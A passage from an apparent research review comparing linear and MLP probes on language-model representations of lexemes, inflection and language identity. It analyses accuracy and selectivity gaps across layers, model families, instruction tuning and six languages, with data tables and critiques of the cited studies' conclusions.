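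This resembles Hewitt and Liang's finding that their MLP did better than the linear probe mainly at telling adjectives from nouns. Li and Subramani's probes choose among all eight labels for every word, so they too can mislabel an adjective in its basic form as a singular noun, but the paper does not report which labels the probes confused. For superlatives, the training method may also contribute. Only 0.5% of the words are superlatives, so the linear probe's target for that label is almost always 0. Minimizing squared error may then keep its superlative scores too low for the probe to choose that label, even when the vectors separate superlatives well.

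### Lexemes through the layers

| Model and probe | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, linear | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| BERT-base, MLP | 90.6 | 88.8 | 80.8 | 71.9 | 62.9 |
| **BERT-base, gap** | 4.8 | 11.5 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, linear | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 86.3 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 84.0 | 56.8 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, gap** | −0.1 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 2.4 | −18.1 |

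Li and Subramani conclude that lexical information is linear in early layers and becomes increasingly nonlinear in later ones. In BERT-base, most of that change happens early. Between the input and 25% depth, the linear probe loses 8.5 points and the MLP only 1.8. From there to the last layer, they lose almost the same amount, 26.6 and 25.9 points. Error reduction peaks at 51% at a quarter of the depth and falls to 25% in the last layer. The later drop in both probes' scores therefore mostly reflects a loss of information that either probe could use, rather than a shift from a linear to a nonlinear form.

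Training seems to cause at least part of the decline. Li and Subramani also probed OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B at several points during training, and lexeme accuracy was higher at early points than at later ones. Words were also easier to identify from Hewitt and Liang's untrained encoder than from either trained layer of ELMo.

The drop in Llama's last layer is part of a wider pattern. At 75% depth, the MLP outperforms the linear probe on lexemes in 18 of the 20 models tested on English. In the last layer, it does worse than the linear probe in 13 of them, all decoders.

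### Why an MLP can score below a linear probe

An MLP with enough hidden units can compute anything a linear probe can. Since ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) = *x*, two hidden units can pass any weighted sum through unchanged. A linear probe for eight inflection labels computes eight weighted sums, so 16 of the MLP's 64 hidden units could reproduce it exactly.

With thousands of lexemes, 64 units are a bottleneck. The MLP must first reduce Llama's 4,096-entry vector to 64 numbers and then compute every lexeme's score from those. The linear probe computes each score from all 4,096 entries. If the probes have one output for each English lexeme, the usual difference in size is reversed:

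| Labels | Linear probe's weights | MLP probe's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 inflections | 32,768 | 262,656 |
| 7,848 lexemes | 32,145,408 | 764,416 |

The MLP is eight times as large as the linear probe for inflection but 42 times smaller for lexemes.

The bottleneck cannot be the whole explanation, because a 64-unit MLP of the same design identified 97.6% of lexemes from Pythia 6.9B's input vectors and 85.7% from the middle of Llama 3.1. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the MLP identified only 7.5% of lexemes, while the linear probe identified 53.0%. Differences in training probably matter too. On inflection in the same layer, where the bottleneck should not matter, the MLP was still 7.2 points behind the linear probe (83.7% against 90.9%).

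In that layer, three directions account for 90% of the variation in the vectors, and this unevenness may have hampered the MLP's step-by-step training. Uneven vectors do not always hurt the MLP, however. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction accounts for 90% of the variation, yet the MLP beats the linear probe by 29.1 points on lexemes.

These explanations are inferences from the probes' settings, since Li and Subramani do not test why the MLP falls behind. Widening the hidden layer would show how much the bottleneck matters, and training a linear probe step by step on the same cross-entropy loss would show the effect of the training method. Without these comparisons, the negative gap in Llama's last layer is poor evidence that lexemes are encoded more linearly there than in the middle layers.

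### What selectivity means for lexemes

Selectivity on lexemes is low at every depth. In BERT-base, the linear probe's selectivity on lexemes is 9.4 points at the input, 13.4 halfway through the layers, and 10.1 in the last layer. Its selectivity on inflection rises from 34.8 to 60.9 points. Li and Subramani infer that models store lexical relationships through memorization.

As with Chinese lexemes, the low values follow almost directly from how the task works. The English data has 11,720 word forms for 7,848 lexemes, or about 1.5 forms each, and the form determines the lexeme except in ambiguous cases such as "saw". A probe that recognizes the form can therefore learn either the real label or the random one. On Pythia 6.9B's input vectors, the linear probe correctly predicted 98.0% of real lexemes and 98.2% of random labels.

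Related forms share a label in the real task, so what a probe learns from "walk" and "walks" can help it with "walked". The control task removes this advantage by giving each form its own random label. Selectivity on lexemes mainly measures this advantage and provides little evidence about how the language model stores words.

The same argument affects how to interpret the lexeme gap. In BERT-base, the MLP's lead over the linear probe rises and falls in a similar way on real and random labels:

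| MLP's lead in BERT-base | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real lexemes | 4.8 | 11.5 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Random labels | 11.7 | 19.0 | 20.8 | 18.5 | 15.5 |

Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP's extra accuracy on lexemes often comes from memorization. But this task mostly requires the probe to recognize the word. The MLP may do better on both sets of labels because the deeper layers store word identity in a form that a linear probe cannot fully recover.

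### The selectivity gap by depth

The MLP is less selective than the linear probe at nearly every depth in both models, which makes the selectivity gap negative:

| Model and labels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, inflection | −20.9 | −17.9 | −14.0 | −9.1 | −7.3 |
| BERT-base, lexemes | −6.9 | −7.5 | −6.5 | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, inflection | 0.9 | −6.2 | −6.8 | −7.2 | −3.4 |
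| Llama 3.1 8B, lexemes | 0.2 | −3.4 | −6.7 | −5.6 | −5.7 |

In BERT-base, the inflection gap moves toward zero because the MLP's advantage on random labels disappears, while its small advantage on real labels hardly changes. In Llama, the gap is near zero at the input layer because the linear probe can already memorize as well as the MLP, with both getting about 87% of the random inflection labels right. The linear probe has 4,096 weights per label for Llama, compared with 768 for BERT-base, which makes memorizing easier.

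Li and Subramani find that the selectivity gap is also near or below zero at most depths in the other English models. They conclude that a linear probe can extract most of the recoverable information about lexemes and inflection. Accuracy supports this conclusion for inflection but not for lexemes, where the MLP is up to 15.5 points more accurate than the linear probe in BERT-base.

### Where information first appears

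A property can be easiest to predict in one layer although the model added most of the information earlier. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, measured what each layer adds to the one before it. They trained an MLP-1 with 64 hidden units on vectors from BERT models for seven languages and computed

gain at layer *i* = accuracy([*h*ᵢ; *h*ᵢ₋₁]) − accuracy(*h*ᵢ₋₁)

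where *h*ᵢ is the word's vector at layer *i*. This is conditional probing with the previous layer in place of the input vector.

They split tagging into words with their most common tag and words with some other tag, such as "blind" used as a verb. They also trained probes to predict how far a word is from its head and from its head's head. In "Mary pushed the old cart", the head of "old" is one word to its right ("cart"), and the head of "cart" is two words to the left of "old" ("pushed"). The table shows results averaged over the seven 12-layer models.

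| Task | Layer with the highest accuracy | Layer with the largest gain | Share of all gains in layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common tag | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Other tag | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Head | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Head's head | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Accuracy peaks in the early or middle layers, but most of the gains come in the first three. The largest gain on less common tags comes especially early, around the point where BERT first adds context. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the most useful features for these tasks may be surprisingly shallow. The pattern is clearer in some models than in others.

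Kunz and Kuhlmann also used the measure from the conditional probing experiments, which captures tag information beyond the word's identity. In four of their seven models, it peaked in an earlier layer for words with an unusual tag than for words with a common one. One might expect the deeper layers to matter most for unusual tags, because the conditional probing experiments found that this information lasts into RoBERTa's deeper layers.

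A gain in probe accuracy can mean that a layer has added information or that it has made existing information easier to extract. Comparing linear and MLP probes could help separate these cases. If a model first stored a property nonlinearly and later made it linear, the MLP's accuracy should rise before the linear probe's. Kunz and Kuhlmann used only an MLP, but Li and Subramani's inflection scores allow a rough check. Between the input and 25% depth, both probes gain 3.7 points in BERT-base, while in Llama 3.1 the linear probe gains 5.9 and the MLP 5.2. The linear probe shows no sign of a delay, although measurements this far apart would miss a delay of only a layer or two.

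Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained both probes at every layer of six recent models to identify which of five languages a sentence is in, a simpler task. Their probes received the vector of the sentence's last token, which at the input carries no information about the other words. Accuracy rose by an average of about 76 points between the input and the first layer. Averaged over layers, the gap between the probes was half a point or less in five of the models and 4.5 points in GPT-OSS-20B. Kim and Lee don't report the gap at each layer, so it is unclear whether GPT-OSS-20B's larger gap is confined to part of the model.

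## How the gap differs across model families and languages

In every model that Li and Subramani tested, linear and MLP probes score almost equally on English inflection halfway through the layers. On lexemes, the MLP scores between 4 points lower and 29 points higher than the linear probe, depending on the model, and neither architecture, size nor instruction tuning explains this variation well. The inflection gap is also small in Chinese, French, German and Russian, but Turkish differs, mainly because the MLP does badly there.

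### English models at the same depth

For inflection at 50% relative depth, the gaps that Li and Subramani measured run from −1.6 points in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to 1.1 points in OLMo 2 7B. Lexemes separate the models much more:

| Model | Parameters | Linear | MLP | Gap at 50% | Error reduction | Gap at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 66.5 | 80.8 | 14.3 | 43% | 15.5 |
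| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 67.1 | 81.7 | 14.6 | 44% | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 61.0 | 90.1 | 29.1 | 75% | 23.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 69.4 | 73.2 | 3.8 | 12% | 2.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9 billion | 86.5 | 82.3 | −4.2 | −31% | −14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 76.9 | 83.1 | 6.2 | 27% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 billion | 79.6 | 85.7 | 6.1 | 30% | 2.4 |

BERT is an encoder, which uses the words on both sides of a word to compute its vector, while the other models in the table are decoders. This difference seems not to matter at the midpoint, where BERT-base and GPT-2 Small, which are similar in size, have almost the same gap. But at 75% depth, BERT-base's gap is nearly twice as large as GPT-2 Small's. The larger encoders, BERT-large and DeBERTa V3 Large, have gaps of 17.7 and 9.2 points at that depth, while GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL have gaps of 5.4 and 4.4.

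Encoders may therefore store words less linearly in their later layers, but three encoders are too few to establish this. Every encoder in the study also differs from every decoder in other ways. GPT-2, for example, splits 42% of the English words into pieces, while BERT splits only 7%. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, found no significant difference in accuracy between decoders and other models, but it did not compare the gap between probes.

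The size of the gap also depends on the depth of the layer being probed. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes are least accurate at identifying the input token in roughly the middle half of a model. A comparison at 50% depth may therefore test the linear probe where its accuracy is close to its lowest.

The midpoint gap falls from 14.3 points in BERT-base to 10.6 in BERT-large, and from 14.6 in GPT-2 Small to 10.7 in GPT-2 XL. Zhou and colleagues likewise measured a smaller gap on dependency labels for Llama-3-8B than for BERT-base or T5-base. Model size therefore seems at first to be a better explanation.

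Larger models usually have longer vectors, which give a linear probe more weights for each lexeme, while Li and Subramani's MLP always has 64 hidden units. From BERT-base to BERT-large, the linear probe gains 7.2 points on real lexemes and 5.8 points on random labels, so much of the improvement may come from the probe's greater ability to recognize word forms. The gap between the linear probe and the MLP could narrow even if BERT-base and BERT-large stored words in the same way.

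Linear probes tend to work better on larger models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used linear probes to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 67 datasets. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets with Pythia-14m and 94.0% with Qwen3-14B, and model size was the best predictor of success. These results do not include MLP scores, so they do not show whether the gap shrinks with size.

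Two pairs of decoders show how much size leaves unexplained:

- **Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B** both have 32 layers and 4,096-entry vectors, but their lexeme gaps are −4.2 and 7.8 points.
- **GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-1.5B** both have about 1.5 billion parameters, but their gaps are 10.7 and 29.1 points.

The amount of training text might explain some of this. OLMo 2 was trained on 4 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion, and the difference in training text is even larger between Qwen2.5 and GPT-2. But the models in each pair also differ in their tokenizers and other details, so we can't isolate the cause from these comparisons.

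### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a finished language model further on examples of requests and good responses. Li and Subramani tested six models before and after this step, which makes for a closer comparison than different families do. They gave both versions the same corpus sentences. The gaps at 50% depth are:

| Model | Inflection, base | Inflection, tuned | Lexemes, base | Lexemes, tuned |
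|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.3 | −0.5 | −4.2 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.3 | −1.6 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.3 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 3.3 |

Instruction tuning has no consistent effect on the lexeme gap, which barely changes in three models, rises by almost 3 points in two and falls by almost 3 in one. The gap varies much more between model families than between a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

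The selectivity gap for inflection is lower after tuning in all six models, by 0.1 to 3.6 points, but at 75% depth it is slightly higher in two of them. Li and Subramani do not report repeated runs, so the smaller changes could be noise.

Instruction tuning can have a larger effect on other probing tasks. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a syntax probe on Llama-3.2-1B fell from 81.2% to 62.5% after tuning. On Gemma-4 E4B, average accuracy over three runs rose from 56.9% to 66.0%. A change in one probe's accuracy is not enough to determine whether the gap between linear and multilayer probes changed.

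### Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2 Small

The MLP's higher selectivity on Qwen2.5-1.5B is not limited to the midpoint, where it scores 64.7 and the linear probe 58.9. For English inflection, it is the more selective probe at every depth that Li and Subramani report, although it is never more accurate:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B, inflection | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | −24.7 | −1.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
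| Difference in control accuracy | −29.6 | −11.8 | −6.1 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Selectivity gap | 4.9 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 4.7 |

At the input, the MLP gets only 66.6% of the real labels right, compared with 91.3% for the linear probe. The MLP counts as more selective because its accuracy on random labels is even lower.

Very large activations, or vector entries, may have disrupted the MLP's training on this model. GPT-2 has them too, but Llama's stay around 30 to 40. Li and Subramani did not test this explanation, and three of their other results fit it poorly:

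- The MLP's worst inflection score in Qwen2.5-1.5B is at the input, where the variation is spread over hundreds of directions and not concentrated in a few.
- In the other five languages, the same model's selectivity gap for inflection is negative at the midpoint, from −1.4 points in Turkish to −17.4 in French.
- On English lexemes at the midpoint, the MLP predicts random labels 31.2 points better than the linear probe does. Large activations did not stop it from memorizing thousands of labels.

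The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B has the same problem at the input, so one unlucky set of starting weights probably doesn't fully explain it. Something about the English inflection runs may matter as much as the model.

On GPT-2 Small's last layer, the MLP gets only 7.5% of lexemes right. It also gets only 1.4% of the random labels right, so it learned almost nothing there. On GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, it gets 55.2% and 57.1% of lexemes right.

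The variation in the last layer is also spread much more evenly across directions in the larger versions. Accounting for 90% of it takes 726 directions in GPT-2 Large and 914 in GPT-2 XL, but only three in GPT-2 Small. Unevenness alone does not explain the failure, though, because a single direction accounts for 90% of the variation halfway through GPT-2 Small, and the MLP still gets 81.7% of lexemes right there.

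The small inflection gaps follow a neater pattern. Li and Subramani measured how unevenly variation is spread across directions in 16 of their English models. In seven of them, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, one direction accounts for 90% of the variation at the midpoint. The linear probe beats the MLP on inflection by 0.3 to 1.6 points in all seven, while the MLP is ahead by 0.3 to 1.1 points in the other nine.

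If BERT and DeBERTa count as separate families, the 16 models come from only eight families, and a split this clean would arise by chance about one time in 56. The pattern was also noticed after the fact, and it disappears on lexemes, where the three uneven families include both the widest gap and the only negative gaps. Rescaling the vectors before training the MLP would directly test whether large activations cause any of these differences.

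### Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish

For languages other than English, Li and Subramani used four versions of Qwen2.5, the multilingual model mT5, and Goldfish, a series of small models that each learn a single language. Qwen2.5-7B allows a comparison of all six languages within one model. At 50% depth, its gaps are:

| Language | Inflection: accuracy gap | Inflection: selectivity gap | Lexemes: accuracy gap | Lexemes: selectivity gap |
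|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.3 | −8.2 | 6.2 | −5.1 |
| Chinese | −0.4 | −10.0 | −4.9 | −0.6 |
| French | 0.6 | −14.4 | 6.1 | −8.0 |
| German | 0.8 | −9.1 | 0.9 | −3.8 |
| Russian | 0.5 | −7.9 | 0.4 | −4.3 |
| Turkish | 1.3 | −5.0 | −23.9 | 12.5 |

At the midpoint, the selectivity gap is negative for all six models on both tasks in Chinese, French, German and Russian. The accuracy gap for inflection in these languages is between −0.7 and 1.4 points.

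In Turkish, the selectivity gap for lexemes is positive in all six models. Li and Subramani describe Turkish as a case where an MLP can extract selective information that a linear probe misses. The accuracies do not support this:

| Model | Linear, lexemes | MLP, lexemes | Accuracy gap | Selectivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish Turkish | 96.8 | 45.9 | −50.9 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.8 | 36.9 | −49.9 | 9.3 |
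| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuned | 85.2 | 36.7 | −48.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.8 | 63.9 | −23.9 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 85.4 | 61.5 | −23.9 | 15.0 |
| mT5-base | 92.2 | 30.0 | −62.2 | 6.7 |

The MLP identifies far fewer lexemes than the linear probe. On Qwen2.5-7B, it trails by 23.9 points on real lexemes and by 36.4 points on random labels. The positive selectivity gap is the difference between these two deficits. The MLP failed to learn information that a linear probe can recover. In Goldfish Turkish, this happens even at the input, where the linear probe scores 97.8% and the MLP 60.1%.

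The results for inflection are more mixed. At the midpoint, the Turkish selectivity gap ranges from −5.0 to 8.2 points. It is highest in mT5, where the MLP is 5.6 points less accurate than the linear probe. The clearest accuracy gain from a hidden layer is in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, where the MLP scores 90.0% and the linear probe 87.5%. The MLP makes a fifth fewer errors, but its gain over the linear probe is larger on random labels, so memorization could explain the improvement.

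Why does the MLP do so badly on Turkish lexemes? The corpora differ in several ways that might matter:

| Language | Words | Lexemes | Forms per lexeme | Words per form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54,816 | 7,848 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Chinese | 44,166 | 11,184 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| French | 115,847 | 13,804 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| German | 84,710 | 24,140 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Russian | 193,320 | 20,943 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
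| Turkish | 20,881 | 3,776 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Turkish has rich morphology. It adds suffixes one after another, so *ev* ("house") becomes *evler* ("houses") and *evlerde* ("in the houses"). Li and Subramani suggest that this produces many rare forms, which would explain why Turkish accuracy depends so strongly on frequency. But Russian has almost as many forms per lexeme in these corpora, and its selectivity gaps are negative. (The ratio probably understates the difference, because a Turkish corpus as large as the Russian one would contain more forms of each lexeme.)

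Rich morphology does not require a nonlinear encoding. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) tested whether a linear map could approximate how Llama-7b relates a word to its plural. It reported results for eight languages, including Turkish and Hungarian, and concluded that the linear relation does not depend on the type of language.

Small data is a more plausible cause. The Turkish corpus is the smallest, about a ninth the size of the Russian one, and an MLP that learns step by step may need more examples. Chinese has the second-smallest corpus, and the MLP trails the linear probe on lexemes in five of the six Chinese models. English fits this explanation less well, because the MLP has a clear lead even though the English corpus is only slightly larger than the Chinese one.

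The lexeme probes may have had even less data than the table suggests. At 25% depth in Qwen2.5-7B, the linear probe predicted 97.6% of the random Turkish labels. That would be impossible on a random sample of the whole corpus, because many test words would be new to the probe: the corpus has 20,881 words and 11,680 forms, so at least 2,479 forms must occur only once. Li and Subramani therefore seem to have left out many rare forms.

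The English test set is also smaller for lexemes (about 3,060 words) than for inflection (about 9,830). If the Turkish data shrank by the same proportion, the lexeme task would have only about 6,500 words for training and testing. A shortage of data is therefore a more likely cause than rare forms, but only a new experiment could separate the two. Training both probes on a Russian sample the size of the Turkish corpus would be a useful start.

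Li and Subramani also state that linear accuracy on lexemes falls most sharply in Turkish, from 95% to 25%, but their detailed results do not match this claim. Averaged over the six models, linear accuracy in Turkish falls from 96.6% a quarter of the way through the layers to 74.8% in the last layer. The drop is larger in German, from 87.3% to 59.3%. The Turkish MLP scores, which average 32.7% in the last layer, are closer to the stated fall.

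### Identifying the language

Results on the easier task of identifying a sentence's language also vary by model and language. Kim and Lee trained their probes on 5,000 sentences per language in English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. These are their average scores over all layers:

| Model | Linear | MLP | Gap | Gap on Chinese sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.2 | 96.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
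| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.2 | 94.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92.9 | 93.0 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| OpenMath2-8B | 95.5 | 95.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| OpenR1-7B | 94.0 | 93.9 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.5 | 89.9 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

Kim and Lee conclude that models encode language almost entirely linearly, and report an average gap of 0.58 points. The average is positive only because of GPT-OSS-20B, and is slightly negative without it. They also give the linear probe's average accuracy as 99.8%, but the scores in the table average 93.2%.

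The gap on Chinese sentences is widest for GPT-OSS-20B, the model on which the linear probe does worst. The linear probe recognizes 71.6% of them and the MLP 80.1%, an error reduction of 30%. The model may encode language less linearly than the others, or its vectors may be harder to learn from in the three passes through the data that Kim and Lee allowed.

Kim and Lee rescaled every vector before giving it to either probe, which should limit the influence of large activations. Li and Subramani do not report doing this. Kim and Lee's MLP shows no large failure on Qwen2.5-7B, but the two studies' tasks are too different to tell whether rescaling would have helped Li and Subramani's MLP.

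An MLP can also do badly in one language and well in another on the same model. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compared the probes on detecting false answers in English, Hindi and Hinglish, which mixes the two. The scores measure how reliably a probe ranks true answers above false ones, with 0.5 as chance. With vectors from the end of the prompt, the MLP on Mistral scored higher than the linear probe in English (0.785 to 0.755) but much lower in Hinglish (0.699 to 0.893). On Llama-3.1, the MLP scored higher in all three languages, but never by more than 0.007. Truthfulness is not a linguistic property, but the Mistral result is another reason not to infer what a model encodes from one poorly performing MLP.

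### The newest and largest models

For grammatical and lexical labels, the largest model with a published gap seems to be Llama 3.1 8B, and the newest seems to be OLMo 2 7B, released in November 2024. If language identity counts as a linguistic property, GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025, is newer and larger than both.

Researchers have probed larger models, but each study used only one kind of probe. Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, trained MLP probes with 128 hidden units on models up to Llama-3-70B. Their tasks included part-of-speech tags, entities, dependencies and semantic roles. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* used linear structural probes on models up to Gemma-3-27B.

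In November 2026, Wang and colleagues measured selectivity for 12 properties at 19 points in the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, but they also used only one type of probe, a linear one, so their results don't measure the gap. Measuring the gap at 70 billion parameters would require training a linear probe on the Llama vectors that Zhang and colleagues used for their MLP probes.
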